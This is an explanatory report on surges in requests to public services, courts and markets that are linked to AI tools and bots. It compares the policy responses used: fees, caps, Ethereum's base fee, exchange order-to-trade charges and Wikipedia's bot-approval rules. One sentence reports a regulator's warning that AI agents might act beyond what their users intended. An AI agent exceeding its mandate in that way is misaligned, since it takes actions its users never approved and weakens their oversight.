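In 87% of the cases, people used language models to write text with little effort, and almost always submitted it by hand. Schmitz and colleagues count ordinary chatbots as agents, but they found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. A CAPTCHA or a ban on bots would therefore have stopped very few of these submissions.

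### Australia: a fee that never took effect

Australian federal agencies received a record 43,456 freedom-of-information (FOI) requests in the year to June 2025. That was 25% more than the year before, but only 5% more than in 2019–20. The Australian information regulator's *Annual report 2024–25* (OAIC, 2025) found no single cause for the increase. The Department of Home Affairs accounted for 62% of it and offered no explanation.

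Australia's health minister, Mark Butler, said the government was "being inundated by anonymous requests", many of them from AI or bots (Region, 2025), but the evidence was much weaker than this claim suggested. According to a Parliament of Australia (2025) briefing on the government's FOI bill, the attorney-general later pointed to nearly 600 requests to eSafety, the online safety regulator, from an automated generator. The Free Speech Union had built the generator, which it described as a web form, to help people ask what eSafety held about them. Home Affairs told senators it had no evidence of receiving requests from AI bots.

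Parliament of Australia's *Key issues* records a more modest claim by the Attorney-General's Department that some agencies had received requests written with AI, which were often so long and unclear that staff had to ask the applicant several times what they wanted. Agencies don't have to record such cases, so nobody knows how many there were.

The bill would have introduced an application fee, banned anonymous requests and let agencies refuse any request that needed more than 40 hours of work. The government hadn't set the fee, but critics expected about A$50, and most Australian states and territories charge between A$30 and A$57.65. People asking for their own personal information would have paid nothing, so the fee would not have applied to most of the growth in requests.

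| Requests mainly for | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 25,119 | 32,109 | 6,990 |
| Other information | 9,587 | 11,347 | 1,760 |
| Total | 34,706 | 43,456 | 8,750 |

About 80% of the increase came from requests for personal information. This category only roughly matches the fee exemption, because it includes some requests about other people. Most requests in the eSafety campaign, the one clear example of automation, would probably also have been exempt, because participants were asking about themselves.

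The A$50 fee would also have covered only about 2% of the cost of a request, since FOI cost agencies A$98 million in 2024–25, or about A$2,255 per request. It would mainly have deterred people, and the Australian Lawyers Alliance argued that it would deter the wrong ones. A foreign government or a large company can easily pay A$50, but a small news outlet that files a hundred requests a year would owe A$5,000.

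The lower house passed the bill in November 2025. According to InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026), the government withdrew it in the Senate on 5 March 2026 because it lacked the votes, and plans to return with a new version. Schmitz and colleagues list the reintroduction of FOI fees among the responses that "appear effective", but Australia never charged the proposed fee, so this case is not evidence that fees work.

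The Department of Veterans' Affairs cut its FOI requests without a fee, from 1,806 to 873 in 2024–25. It credits its practice of giving people records directly, outside the FOI process. Some of the work has only moved to another office, but direct release can be quicker and cheaper than a formal decision.

### Germany: urgent applications to the social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance. Schmitz and colleagues cite a legal news site's report that caseloads at some of these courts rose by 55% in 2025, and that the courts largely attributed the rise to AI. New cases rose by only 15.6% in Berlin (Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg, 2026) and 8.2% in Saxony (Sächsische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit, *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit*). In North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, claims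 rose by 9.3% to 66,308, which is still well below the 89,384 recorded in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released (Justiz NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten*, 2026).

The 55% may refer to urgent applications, in which someone asks a judge for a provisional order before the full case is decided. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) reports that these applications rose by 53.2% at one court, while all new cases there rose by 13.4%.

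Chatbots could well be driving the rise in caseloads. A judges' association, the Neue Richtervereinigung (2026), reports that chatbots sometimes advise people to seek an urgent court order before they have applied for the benefit at the jobcentre. People often send the chatbot's text to the court unchecked, with irrelevant or invented content, and then ignore the judge's requests for documents. Judges still have to deal with all of it. AI isn't the only possible cause, though. In a document from the state parliament, the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's government attributes a slight increase there to changes in the law and a weak economy.

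In August 2026, the president of the Federal Social Court warned in the newspaper taz that AI had led to a massive increase in urgent proceedings and could block the courts. The state justice ministers called for countermeasures in November, possibly including a "protective fee". They have only just begun to discuss the fee, so there is no effect to measure yet.

### Japan: blocking by internet address

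Japan's government invites public comments on its Strategic Energy Plan. Schmitz and colleagues classify the consultation as a case where comments increased in both number and length. The authorities blocked comments by IP address and dismissed them in batches. Schmitz and colleagues write that batch dismissal appears effective, but they didn't measure whether any government's response worked.

Blocking by IP address has the same weaknesses here as rate limits per address. Answering comments in batches is easier to defend. Officials can consider an argument once even if 5,000 people send it, because a consultation isn't a vote. But they may overlook a new point in a comment that otherwise looks like the rest.

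### Friction as rationing

Little is lost when a spammer gives up, but many extra requests to government may come from people who were already entitled to something. Public services have long rationed access through lengthy forms and obscure rules, so some eligible people never apply.

Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, tested how easily an agent could remove this barrier. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, he describes asking one whether his home was in a fair band for council tax, a British property tax. The agent told him that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested next steps. He stopped it there, but estimates that it could have gathered evidence and submitted an appeal for about 12 pence.

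Loosemore (2026), in *The end to governing in prose*, argues that friction mostly excludes the people who need services most, and that their problems later reappear elsewhere at greater cost. A surge in requests can therefore mean that a service is finally reaching these people, though not every surge does. Schmitz and colleagues note that there is no evidence that claimants in the German social courts have become more likely to win. But even if their chances stay the same, more claims mean more people receiving money they are owed.

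### What a fee does to good and bad claims

An invented example shows how a fee can remove the wrong claims. Suppose a successful claim is worth $400, and an agent prepares it for almost nothing. There are four groups of 100 people:

- Poor people with strong cases have an 80% chance of winning. They have $20 to spare today.
- Poor people with weak cases have a 5% chance and also have $20 to spare.
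- Better-off people with strong cases have an 80% chance and $500 to spare.
- Better-off people with weak cases have a 15% chance and $500 to spare, and each of them has five separate claims.

Everyone else has one claim. People file whenever they expect to gain and can afford to.

| Rule | Poor, strong | Poor, weak | Better off, strong | Better off, weak | Total claims | Claims that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
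| No limit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 | 800 | 240 |
| $50 fee in advance | 0 | 0 | 100 | 500 | 600 | 155 |
| $100 deposit, returned to winners | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| $100 charge to losers after the decision | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 160 |
| One claim per person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 180 |

Any fee above $20 excludes all poor claimants, however good their cases. Better-off people with weak cases keep filing until the fee reaches $60, the average value of their claims. The $50 fee removes 200 claims, 85 of which would have succeeded, and keeps 500, only 75 of which will succeed.

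Refunding the fee to winners makes it much better at discouraging weak claims. If the award is $B$ and the refundable fee is $F$, filing is worthwhile only when the chance of success $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{F}{B + F}$$

With an award of $400 and a $100 deposit refunded to winners, filing makes money on average only if the chance of winning is above 20%. But a refund doesn't help people who can't pay the deposit. Charging losers after the decision solves this problem and gives the best mix of claims in the table. However, some losers won't be able to pay, and a cautious person with a strong case may be too afraid of a $100 debt to file.

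A hardship waiver would also let poor claimants file, and Australia's bill required one. But the Centre for Public Integrity warned that such waivers can be difficult to obtain, and applying for one means filling in another form.

If FOI fees are refunded for successful requests, someone has to decide which requests succeeded. An agency that keeps the fee when it refuses a request has a small incentive to refuse. Agencies already get many decisions wrong. Australia's regulator completed 248 formal reviews of FOI decisions in 2024–25 and set aside 62% of them. Applicants had chosen to challenge those decisions, so the error rate across all requests is probably lower.

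The cap of one claim per person requires no payment, so it treats rich and poor alike. In the example it stops 400 claims, all from the people who file most, but 60 of those would have succeeded. A real cap could also hurt someone who loses a job, a home and their health in the same year and has several valid claims. It also requires a way to tell claimants apart. This is easy in court, where claimants give their names, but harder for FOI requests, where journalists and whistleblowers have good reasons to stay anonymous. Anonymous credentials could in principle enforce a limit without names.

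Claims companies can get around a cap by filing for thousands of people, each within the limit. When objections to municipal property valuations surged in the Netherlands, a narrow reform stopped companies from collecting fees on certain types of request, which removed their incentive to file them.

### Long requests

In 34 of the 84 cases, services reported longer or more complex requests but not more of them. A volume cap would not have helped these services, and a flat fee is the same for one page as for a thousand. Some submissions in the German social court cases ran to more than 4,000 pages. At two minutes a page, a judge would need more than 133 hours to read one.

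Australia's proposed limit of 40 hours per request addressed the size of requests, some of which the department said had taken more than 200 hours. Local Government Lawyer notes in *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* that British authorities can already refuse FOI requests that would cost too much to answer. But an agent could easily split a 200-hour request into five 40-hour ones, so a limit on hours also needs a limit on the number of requests per person.

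Limits on hours can block valuable work as well. The investigative researcher Emily Mitchell told the Senate committee that many of her inquiries had needed more than 40 hours, including one into hundreds of incidents in immigration detention. The time a request takes also depends on how well an agency keeps its files, so an agency with disorganised records could refuse a request that a better-organised one would answer in a day. In an OAIC survey, only 29% of Australian agencies had an integrated records system.

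### Building capacity instead

Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had responded in over half of the cases, mostly with small measures. They added friction in 14 cases, introduced AI tools in 21 and redesigned something in 13. Friction is popular because an office can introduce it within days, while rebuilding a service can take years.

**Structured forms.** A form with specific questions and short answers limits length and is easier to process. Before accepting an urgent application, a German court could ask whether the person has already applied to the jobcentre. That would address one of the judges' main complaints without charging anyone. However, forms work badly for people whose circumstances don't match the options given, and it is often unclear whether an office may lawfully refuse free text.

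**Digital identity.** If a service can verify who is applying, it can enforce a cap per person and fill in details it already holds. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, though the quality varies widely. Digital identity helps limit the number of requests more than their length, and it makes access harder for people who lack documents or need anonymity.

**AI triage.** Software can summarise long submissions, group similar ones and route simple cases. Brazil uses AI to detect fake medical certificates, and British planning authorities use it to analyse public comments. *When AI floods government services* (2026), by the Dutch research institute TNO and Schmitz, warns of bias, decisions that officials can't explain and dependence on suppliers. Many countries restrict automated decisions by law, so a person may still have to read the file.

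**Payment without an application.** If the government already knows someone qualifies for a benefit, it can pay without waiting for a claim. Loosemore suggests that the state make people an offer and ask them to correct any mistakes, and notes that the British state pension already works much like this. Paying this way keeps claims out of the queue, but the government needs accurate data on people's lives and rules simple enough for a computer to apply. Loosemore expects officials to lose much of their discretion in unusual cases. He also expects governments to restrict appeals, because agents will appeal every decision by default, and thinks this will cause real suffering.

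Better organisation can speed up reviews even without new technology. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner cut the average time to review a freedom of information decision from 13.5 months to 7.2, partly by handling similar cases together and simplifying its templates. But it received 2,206 requests for review in the nine months to March 2026, 46% more than in the same period a year earlier, and completed only 1,811.

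The British civic technology group mySociety wants governments to reduce the need for separate requests. Its *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* distinguishes between requests that benefit only the applicant, requests that also benefit others, and contests in which one side's gain is another's loss. The group's website, WhatDoTheyKnow, publishes FOI requests and the answers, so one person's request can save others from asking. Publication suits government policy documents better than personal records, which are the subject of about three-quarters of Australian requests. For personal records, direct access like that offered by Veterans' Affairs is more useful.

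mySociety gives planning disputes as an example of a contest. If officials treat the number of objections as a measure of public feeling, both sides have a reason to generate more submissions, so mySociety would replace the contest with a more collaborative process. Where a service can't meet demand, mySociety wants the government to choose its selection criteria openly. The British Academy, for example, picks partly at random among grant applications that score above a cutoff, which spares applicants and reviewers a contest over tiny differences.

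As more immediate steps, Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments check which services are most exposed, connect those services to digital identity, and find out which limits and AI tools the law allows. They expect friction to prevent outright collapse, as it did in earlier surges, but to make access less fair. Loosemore thinks more friction would start an arms race that both governments and citizens would lose.

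They may mean different kinds of friction. Agents can already handle obscure rules and long forms, so making the rules more obscure or the forms longer would mainly burden people without an agent. A fee or an in-person appointment still takes money or time however capable the agent is, so it would probably hold back demand for longer, but with all the unfairness in the table above.

Extra capacity shortens the queue but may increase the cost of benefits. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its budgets on how many people have claimed in the past, and fewer people claim than qualify. If agents or automatic payments get benefits to the rest, the government will have to find more money or openly reduce entitlements.

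## Exchanges and blockchains: congestion prices in use

Australia withdrew its fee for information requests before anyone had paid it, but stock exchanges have charged automated traders for heavy traffic for more than a decade. Since August 2021, the blockchain Ethereum has recalculated its price after every block of transactions, now every twelve seconds. Exchanges and blockchains record each action, so researchers can measure the effects of a charge.

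### The order-to-trade ratio

Most orders on a stock exchange never lead to a trade. A market maker is a firm that offers to buy and sell the same stock at slightly different prices, say $9.99 and $10.01, and earns the gap between them, called the spread. When news arrives, the firm has to cancel both offers before better-informed traders take advantage of the old prices. High-frequency traders do this with programs that react in fractions of a second and can send dozens of messages per trade.

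The order-to-trade ratio is the number of orders a firm sends divided by the number of trades it makes. An exchange that charges for a high ratio usually sets a threshold and bills the excess:

$$\text{fee} = f \times \max(0,\; O - \theta T)$$

Here $O$ is the number of orders, $T$ the number of trades, $\theta$ the threshold and $f$ the charge per order.

Suppose the threshold is 100 orders per trade and the charge is one euro cent for each order above it. A firm that sends 50,000 orders and makes 200 trades has a ratio of 250. Its first 20,000 orders are free, and it pays €300 for the other 30,000. Another firm also sends 50,000 orders but makes 1,000 trades. Its ratio is 50, so it pays nothing, although it puts at least as much load on the exchange's computers.

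This fee penalises orders that don't lead to trades and is the same at quiet and busy times, so it isn't a congestion price. It also rewards trading for its own sake, because each extra trade lets the first firm send another 100 orders for free, which saves it €1.

### Canada's charge per message

On 1 April 2012, IIROC, the Canadian regulator that monitors stock trading and recovers its costs from the industry, began charging for messages as well as trades. A message is a trade or a new, changed or cancelled order. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, compared March with April for the stocks of 248 companies.

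The charge was about 0.022 cents per message. It fell mainly on 94 of the 3,516 trader identities in the data, because those 94 sent 82% of all messages. On average, each of them sent 250,000 messages a day and took part in about 5,000 trades. At April's rates, each would have paid an average of about $55 a day for messages and $275 for trades.

Even so, the total fell from 20.0 million messages a day to 14.6 million. Malinova and colleagues think the charge had a larger effect than its size suggests because traders were uncertain what they would owe. IIROC calculated each month's bills afterwards from each trader's share of all messages, so nobody knew the price in advance. A trader could have faced a large bill if others had cut back.

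This way of sharing costs is almost the reverse of a congestion price. By the paper's estimates, IIROC had to recover about $850,000 a month from roughly 3.3 billion messages, or 0.026 cents each. If traders send 30% fewer messages and the costs stay the same, the charge rises to 0.037 cents, whereas a congestion price would fall.

As messages fell, spreads widened by 9%. Market makers who update their offers less often run a greater risk of trading at an old price, and they ask for a wider spread in return. The losses didn't fall where one might expect:

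- Small investors paid no more than before when they accepted someone else's offer. But they also post offers of their own, which account for 46% of what they trade, and those did worse. For every $10,000 they traded, they lost about $6.40 by the end of the day in April, compared with $3.90 in March.
- Institutions that trade in large amounts paid wider spreads, but they earned more on the trades they initiated. Their overall returns didn't change significantly.

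Other studies of the same fee had similar results. *Do High-Frequency Traders Improve your Implementation Shortfall?* found that the fee raised costs for small, uninformed trades and lowered them for large, informed ones. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019), using a separate dataset, found that messages from high-frequency traders fell by about 20%.

A comparison of two months in one country can't rule out other causes, but Malinova and colleagues knew of nothing else that could explain such a sudden drop. They also cite a later study of a smaller Canadian exchange that confirmed the wider spreads over 19 months.

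### Italy's fee on unexecuted orders

Italy's main exchange introduced an order-to-trade fee on 2 April 2012, one day after Canada's change. Consob, the Italian regulator, wanted the fee because orders that traders cancel immediately can give a false picture of supply and demand, and because the growing number of orders could overload the exchange.

The exchange calculates each member firm's order-to-trade ratio every day (Friederich and Payne, 2015, *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*). It charges one euro cent per excess order for ratios between 100 and 500, two cents for ratios up to 1,000, and two and a half cents above that. No firm pays more than €1,000 a day. A firm charged one cent per excess order reaches this maximum at 100,000 excess orders, and the rest of its orders that day are free.

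The fee still changed behaviour. Consob found that the average daily ratio had ranged from 30 to 200 before the fee and was 10 or less afterwards. Only seven firms had averaged more than 100, and revenue from the fee fell almost to zero. Friederich and Payne suspect that these firms worried less about paying €1,000 a day than about provoking the regulator into harsher measures. If so, the Italian case is evidence about the threat of regulation as well as about prices.

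To measure the fee's effect on the market, Friederich and Payne matched 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar ones from France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium. They then compared how the two groups changed from the two months before the fee to the two months after it.

| Measure | Change in Italian stocks relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Spread | No significant change |
| Depth at the best prices | Down about 20% |
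| Depth across the five best prices | Down about 30% |
| Price movement after a trade | Up about 45% |
| Value of trading | Down roughly 10% |

Depth is the number or value of shares that people are offering to buy or sell at a given price. In an invented example, buyers are waiting to take 1,000 shares at $10.00 and another 1,000 at each cent below that. A pension fund that sells 4,000 shares at once gets $60 less than if it had sold them all at $10.00. If buyers want only 800 shares at each price, the fund has to go one cent further down and gets $80 less. This loss reduces what the fund can pay savers, although they will never see it on a bill.

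Traders could have moved to rival exchanges that didn't charge the fee, and the Milan exchange's share of trading fell from 81.7% to 78.7%. But Friederich and Payne found that depth also fell across all the exchanges combined, so most of the depth Milan lost didn't reappear elsewhere.

*Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?* (Capelle-Blancard, 2015) found that the same fee had no meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because both found that spreads didn't change, and Capelle-Blancard's daily data didn't include depth, where Friederich and Payne found the damage.

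The American exchange Direct Edge abandoned a similar scheme in 2012 after three months. The scheme penalised firms that sent more than 100 messages per trade. The exchange concluded that the penalty was discouraging offers further from the best price, particularly in stocks that rarely trade.

### Oslo's exemptions

Oslo's exchange designed its fee to avoid this problem. Since September 2012, it has charged 0.05 kroner for each order beyond 70 per trade, but it doesn't count orders that stay unchanged for more than a second or changes that improve a price or quantity. A market maker that moves its buy and sell offers up or down together improves one of them, so at most half of these changes count. Executed orders worth less than 500 kroner don't count as trades, which stops firms from making tiny trades to lower their ratio of orders to trades.

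Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2017), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that members with very high order-to-trade ratios reduced them and that spreads and depth held up. They attribute the stable liquidity to the fee's exemptions. But the average ratio had already fallen from 24.4 in autumn 2011 to 17.3 in spring 2012, before most of the market knew about the fee, and afterwards it fell only to 16.7. Liquidity may have held up partly because the fee changed so little overall. For the largest companies, where high-frequency traders are most active, the drop was bigger, from 27.8 to 20.3.

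The three countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that Oslo's exemptions caused the different results, but the exemptions address the right problem. An offer to buy shares can help other people even if nobody accepts it, unlike an unanswered spam email, which has no value. The Canadian and Italian fees didn't distinguish between useful offers and noise.

### Brokers as gatekeepers

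Financial markets avoid much of the multiple-account problem because ordinary traders can't connect to an exchange anonymously. In Canada, every order goes through a licensed broker and carries an identifier for a trading desk or a client with direct access, so IIROC could tell who was sending the messages. IIROC bills brokers and exchanges. Malinova and colleagues understand that brokers pass the charge on to very active clients but recover it from small investors only through ordinary commissions. A small investor might therefore pay nothing extra for the messages their own program sends.

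Exchanges also limit the rate of traffic on each connection. EU law requires them to limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to trades and to be able to slow the flow of orders when their systems are close to capacity.

In the United States, some brokers used to let clients send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first. The Securities and Exchange Commission ended this practice, known as naked access, with its 2010 market access rule. Brokers must now run automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed the client's credit limit or looks like a mistake because of its price, size or repetition. The rule requires brokers to choose suitable limits and holds them responsible for those limits, but it doesn't set a maximum number of orders per second.

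These checks should catch an AI agent that gets stuck in a loop and sends the same order a thousand times. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents might act beyond what their users intended, and suggested that firms track what agents do and decide where a person has to approve it.

### Thresholds for order speed

Some rules apply only to fast traders. India's 2025 framework for small investors who use trading programs requires any program that sends more than ten orders a second to be registered with the exchange. In the EU, an automated trader that averages at least two messages a second in one stock, or four across an exchange, can count as high-frequency and need a licence.

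India's threshold is close to the rate of the heaviest Canadian traders in 2012, since 250,000 messages over a trading day of six and a half hours is about eleven a second. A program could send 225,000 orders in one Indian trading day without registering. An agent that consults a language model before each order will rarely come near ten orders a second, so speed thresholds mostly won't affect it. But the agent could write a simple program that trades fast enough to cross the threshold.

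### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum is a blockchain that records payments and runs programs. It measures the computation in each transaction in units called gas, and a simple transfer uses 21,000. Users once bid for space in new blocks, and block producers picked the highest bids. Buterin, Conner and colleagues (2019), in *EIP 1559*, objected that prices varied widely while the work of processing an extra transaction stayed about the same. The lowest successful bid was usually around 2 gwei per unit of gas (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency) but had once passed 200. Users also had to guess what others would bid, and often paid too much.

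Under the system that replaced these auctions, software sets a minimum price called the base fee. As Feist (2022), in *Exponential EIP-1559 explainer*, writes the rule, the next block's fee is

$$b_{i+1} = b_i\left(1 + \frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{g_i - T}{T}\right)$$

where $b_i$ is the current base fee, $g_i$ is the gas that the current block uses and $T$ is the target. The target is half the maximum block size. With today's maximum of 60 million gas, the target is 30 million. A full block therefore raises the fee by an eighth, and an empty one lowers it by an eighth.

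This example starts with a base fee of 8 gwei.

| Block | Base fee | Gas used | Effect on the next block's fee | Cost of a simple transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 gwei | 60 million | +12.5% | 168,000 gwei |
| 2 | 9.00 gwei | 45 million | +6.25% | 189,000 gwei |
| 3 | 9.56 gwei | 15 million | −6.25% | about 200,800 gwei |

The fourth block's fee is 8.96 gwei. Six full blocks in a row, which take 72 seconds, double the fee, and twenty raise it more than tenfold in four minutes. Ethereum combines this fee with a hard cap on block size. The fee keeps average use near the target, and the cap protects the network's computers in the seconds before a rising fee has had time to reduce demand.

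Users can add a tip for the block's producer, but the network destroys, or "burns", the base fee. If producers kept it, they could fill blocks with their own transactions at no cost, drive up the fee and collect more from everyone else. Burning coins benefits everyone who holds the rest, because fewer remain, and it doesn't waste electricity as proof of work does.

Manipulating this price costs much more than the roughly $1.20 that Lee and colleagues spent to raise the effort in Tor's puzzle. Suppose ordinary users fill half of each Ethereum block, and an attacker wants to double a base fee of 8 gwei. The attacker must buy the other half of six blocks in a row, which costs almost 2 ether in burned fees, and more if the rising price drives ordinary users away. The fee starts to fall as soon as the attacker stops.

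### What the base fee changed

Liu, Lu and colleagues found in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (2022) that the new system shortened waiting times and narrowed the differences between what users in the same block paid. It had only a small effect on overall fee levels, as one would expect, since a better way of setting the price doesn't create more block space. The slack in each block probably helped shorten the waits, because a sudden burst of transactions can go into one oversized block, and the higher fee then makes the next ones smaller.

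The price also holds use close to the target. Since Ethereum changed how it produces blocks in September 2022, average use has exceeded the target by only about 2%. The excess comes from the formula. If a full block follows an empty one, average use is exactly on target, but the fee ends up at 1.125 × 0.875 = 0.984 of its starting level, which lets in slightly more traffic. The exponential version that Feist explains doesn't have this drift.

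Ethereum's developers plan to raise the maximum block size from 60 million gas to 200 million and change how much gas transactions need. *From 60M to 200M* (2026) simulated the first day under twelve assumptions about demand. Fees spiked at first, because the new gas costs apply at once while the maximum takes about four hours to rise. Fees then fell as capacity grew, and gas use settled around the new target of 100 million. Nobody has to work out the right price in advance, but the size of the spike depends heavily on demand. The Ethereum Foundation has scheduled the change for a test network on 15 December 2026.

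### Trading bots on low-fee networks

Fees are far lower on rollups, networks that process transactions themselves and store compressed records on Ethereum. Base, where Ling and colleagues counted x402 payments, is a rollup. In 2025, Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* showed how bots use this cheap capacity. MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from placing a transaction in the right position in a block.

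These bots look for arbitrage, buying a digital coin on one exchange and selling it for slightly more on another. Pending transactions are private on Base, so a bot can't detect a price difference in advance. Instead, it sends a transaction that checks prices on several exchanges when it runs, trades if there is a profit, and otherwise stops. Flashbots followed one bot that made 12 cents on a successful trade and paid 2 cents in fees for it. The bot sent about 350 failed attempts for each success.

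| Network, early 2025 | Bots' share of gas | Bots' share of fees |
|---|---|---|
| OP Mainnet | 57% | 9% |
| Base, February | 56% | 14% |

Everyone in a block pays the same base fee per unit of gas, so the gap probably comes mostly from tips and from the separate charge for storing data on Ethereum. A failed attempt uses a lot of computation but relatively little data. On Base, the bots accounted for only 26% of the data.

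Extra capacity didn't help other users much. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base increased the gas it processed from 15 million to 26 million a second, and bots used almost all of the increase. Their demand also kept the base fee up for everyone else. Two operators generated more than 80% of this traffic. They kept switching to new programs, so a cap per program would not have stopped them. The switching also made the market look less concentrated, but Flashbots traced the profits to the same addresses.

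Flashbots develops auctions that would replace this traffic, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is serious. It also counted transactions as spam only if they checked prices at least four times and moved no coins, a definition bots could easily evade. Still, *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* used a different method and found similar shares for arbitrage in the first quarter of 2025 on two chains. Arbitrage used 51% of gas on Base and 55% on Optimism (another name for OP Mainnet), but only 7% on Arbitrum. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* put spam at around a quarter of gas on both Base and Arbitrum over all of 2025. The share depends on the definition and the period, but all three sources found substantial use by bots.

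### Charging for attempts or for successes

A simple model explains why cheap failures lead to so many attempts. Suppose an opportunity is worth $V$ to whoever gets there first, each attempt costs $f$, and every attempt has the same chance of winning. Traders keep adding attempts until the expected gain from one more only just covers its cost. With $N$ attempts, this happens when

$$\frac{V}{N} = f, \quad\text{so}\quad N = \frac{V}{f}$$

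If the fee halves, the number of attempts doubles. This is why extra capacity can disappear so quickly when it makes transactions cheaper. For an opportunity worth 12 cents, the model gives these results:

| Charge | Attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.03 cents per attempt | 400 |
| 0.03 cents per attempt, plus 6 cents from the winner | 200 |
| 0.3 cents per attempt | 40 |
| 3 cents per attempt | 4 |

Adding 0.27 cents to the price of each attempt cuts the number of attempts by 90%, while taking half of the winner's profit only halves it. The network would have to take 11.88 of the 12 cents to get down to four attempts by charging only the winner more.

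The same reasoning applies to other platforms that spend most of their work on failed attempts. A journal that charges authors only when it publishes a paper does little to discourage speculative submissions, while a fee per submission, like the one at IJCAI-ECAI, discourages the least promising ones first. A court deposit that winners get back charges only those who lose, which is why it worked so well against weak claims in the earlier example.

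But the Italian order-to-trade fee also charged for failures, and it reduced liquidity. An order that nobody accepts may still have given other traders a better price to choose from, while a bot's failed arbitrage attempt leaves nothing that anyone else can use. Charging for failures works best when failed attempts have no value to other people.

Inference costs also act like a charge per attempt. If an agent spends one cent on inference each time it looks for a 12-cent opportunity, the model allows only about 12 attempts instead of 400. But the agent can avoid most of this cost by writing a small arbitrage program once and leaving it to run.

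Some networks have made attempts more expensive. Base now has a minimum base fee, so an attempt costs something even when blocks are far from full. Above this minimum, the fee rises by at most 0.4% per block, so it takes about 174 blocks to double at the fastest, compared with six on Ethereum. Base can also limit volume directly by delaying transactions, however much their senders tip, when it is short of space to store data on Ethereum.

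The blockchain Monad addresses failed attempts by adjusting its fee according to the gas that transactions reserve, not the gas they use. A bot that reserves enough gas for a trade but stops after checking prices therefore pushes up the fee as much as if it had traded. The rule, described in Category Labs' *Redesigning a Base Fee for Monad*, also sets a minimum fee.

Flashbots wants to move the contest off the blockchain. Bots would see pending transactions inside secure hardware that stops them from leaking the information or trading ahead of users. They would then bid money for the place right after a transaction that creates an opportunity. Only the winner's trade would go into the block, so the network could charge for success without hundreds of failed attempts using up capacity. However, each auction takes time, so a network that uses them can't make blocks as fast as it could without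 them.

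## Wikipedia's bot rules: limits set by the users themselves

Exchanges and blockchains charge anyone who sends them heavy traffic. English Wikipedia charges nothing for edits, but its volunteer editors decide which bots (automated editing programs) may edit. These editors also check other people's changes, so much of the work of dealing with a faulty bot falls to them. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the servers, separately limits how fast programs can read the site.

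The rules for bots grew out of an early dispute over mass editing. In October 2002, a program called rambot used census data to create about 30,000 articles on American towns and counties. The new articles swamped the list of recent changes that editors watched for vandalism, and people argued over whether a program should write articles. The articles stayed, but editors began to require approval for bots, and developers added a "bot" flag that hides a bot's edits from that list by default.

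### How a bot gets approved

Wikipedia's bot policy sets out the process:

1. The operator, who should be an experienced editor in good standing, files a public request that states exactly what the bot will do.
2. Other editors comment, and the operator has to show that there is consensus for the task.
3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a team of technically skilled volunteers, usually allows a short trial, often of 50 edits. The operator reviews these edits and repairs any mistakes.
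4. If the group approves the task, the bot's account gets the flag.
5. The bot edits only from that account, which must name its operator. The operator remains responsible for any damage, and any administrator can block the bot if it strays from its task.

*Android Mouse Bot req3*, an archived Wikipedia bot request for approval, shows how narrow a task can be. The bot would run once, at seven edits a minute, and add "place=top" to the trivia notice wherever it stood at the top of an article. A completely new task usually needs a new request, even if the bot already has a flag.

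Unsupervised bots generally aren't allowed to make changes that depend on context. This includes correcting spelling, because a program may wrongly change a quotation or an unusual name. The policy allows exceptions, such as a bot that removes vandalism and makes mistakes at a rate the community has accepted. Anyone who wants to create pages on a large scale needs approval. Editors never set a threshold for this, but nobody opposed a suggestion of "anything more than 25 or 50".

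A trial probably reveals less about an AI agent than about a simple program. A program that adds the same parameter to every page will usually show a fault within a few edits, while an agent's mistakes can differ from page to page. If an agent gets 1% of its edits wrong at random, the chance that a trial of 50 edits contains no mistakes is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

At 20 edits a minute, the same agent would then make 288 bad edits a day.

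### Edit speed and maxlag

A bot should normally make no more than twenty edits a minute without explicit approval. That still allows 28,800 edits a day, which would take one person 80 hours to check at ten seconds each. Under the policy, operators should therefore run all but the most urgent tasks slowly enough for people to review the edits when necessary. Removing vandalism can justify a higher speed than renaming categories.

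Giving reviewers time to catch problems remained a reason for speed limits after the servers improved. Vituzzu (2016) pointed out on Wikimedia's task tracker that a limit of five edits a minute dated from 2007, before the servers became much faster. Another contributor replied that the delay between edits also gives people a chance to catch a malfunctioning bot.

The maxlag parameter deals with server load. Wikipedia stores each edit in a main database, and other servers keep copies that answer most requests to read. When edits arrive too quickly, the copies fall behind. Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker, describes what happens when a bot adds "maxlag=5" to a request:

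1. If the copies are no more than five seconds behind, the server handles the request as usual.
2. If they are further behind, the server refuses immediately.
3. The bot waits and tries again.

Bots therefore work quickly at quiet times and wait at busy ones, which resembles a congestion price with delay in place of money. A volunteer explained in a Wikimedia Phabricator discussion that human editors have priority at busy times because nobody wants to waste their time by rejecting their edits. Pywikibot, a widely used program for running bots, usually waits about five seconds after a refusal, then a little longer each time, and gives up after 15 retries by default.

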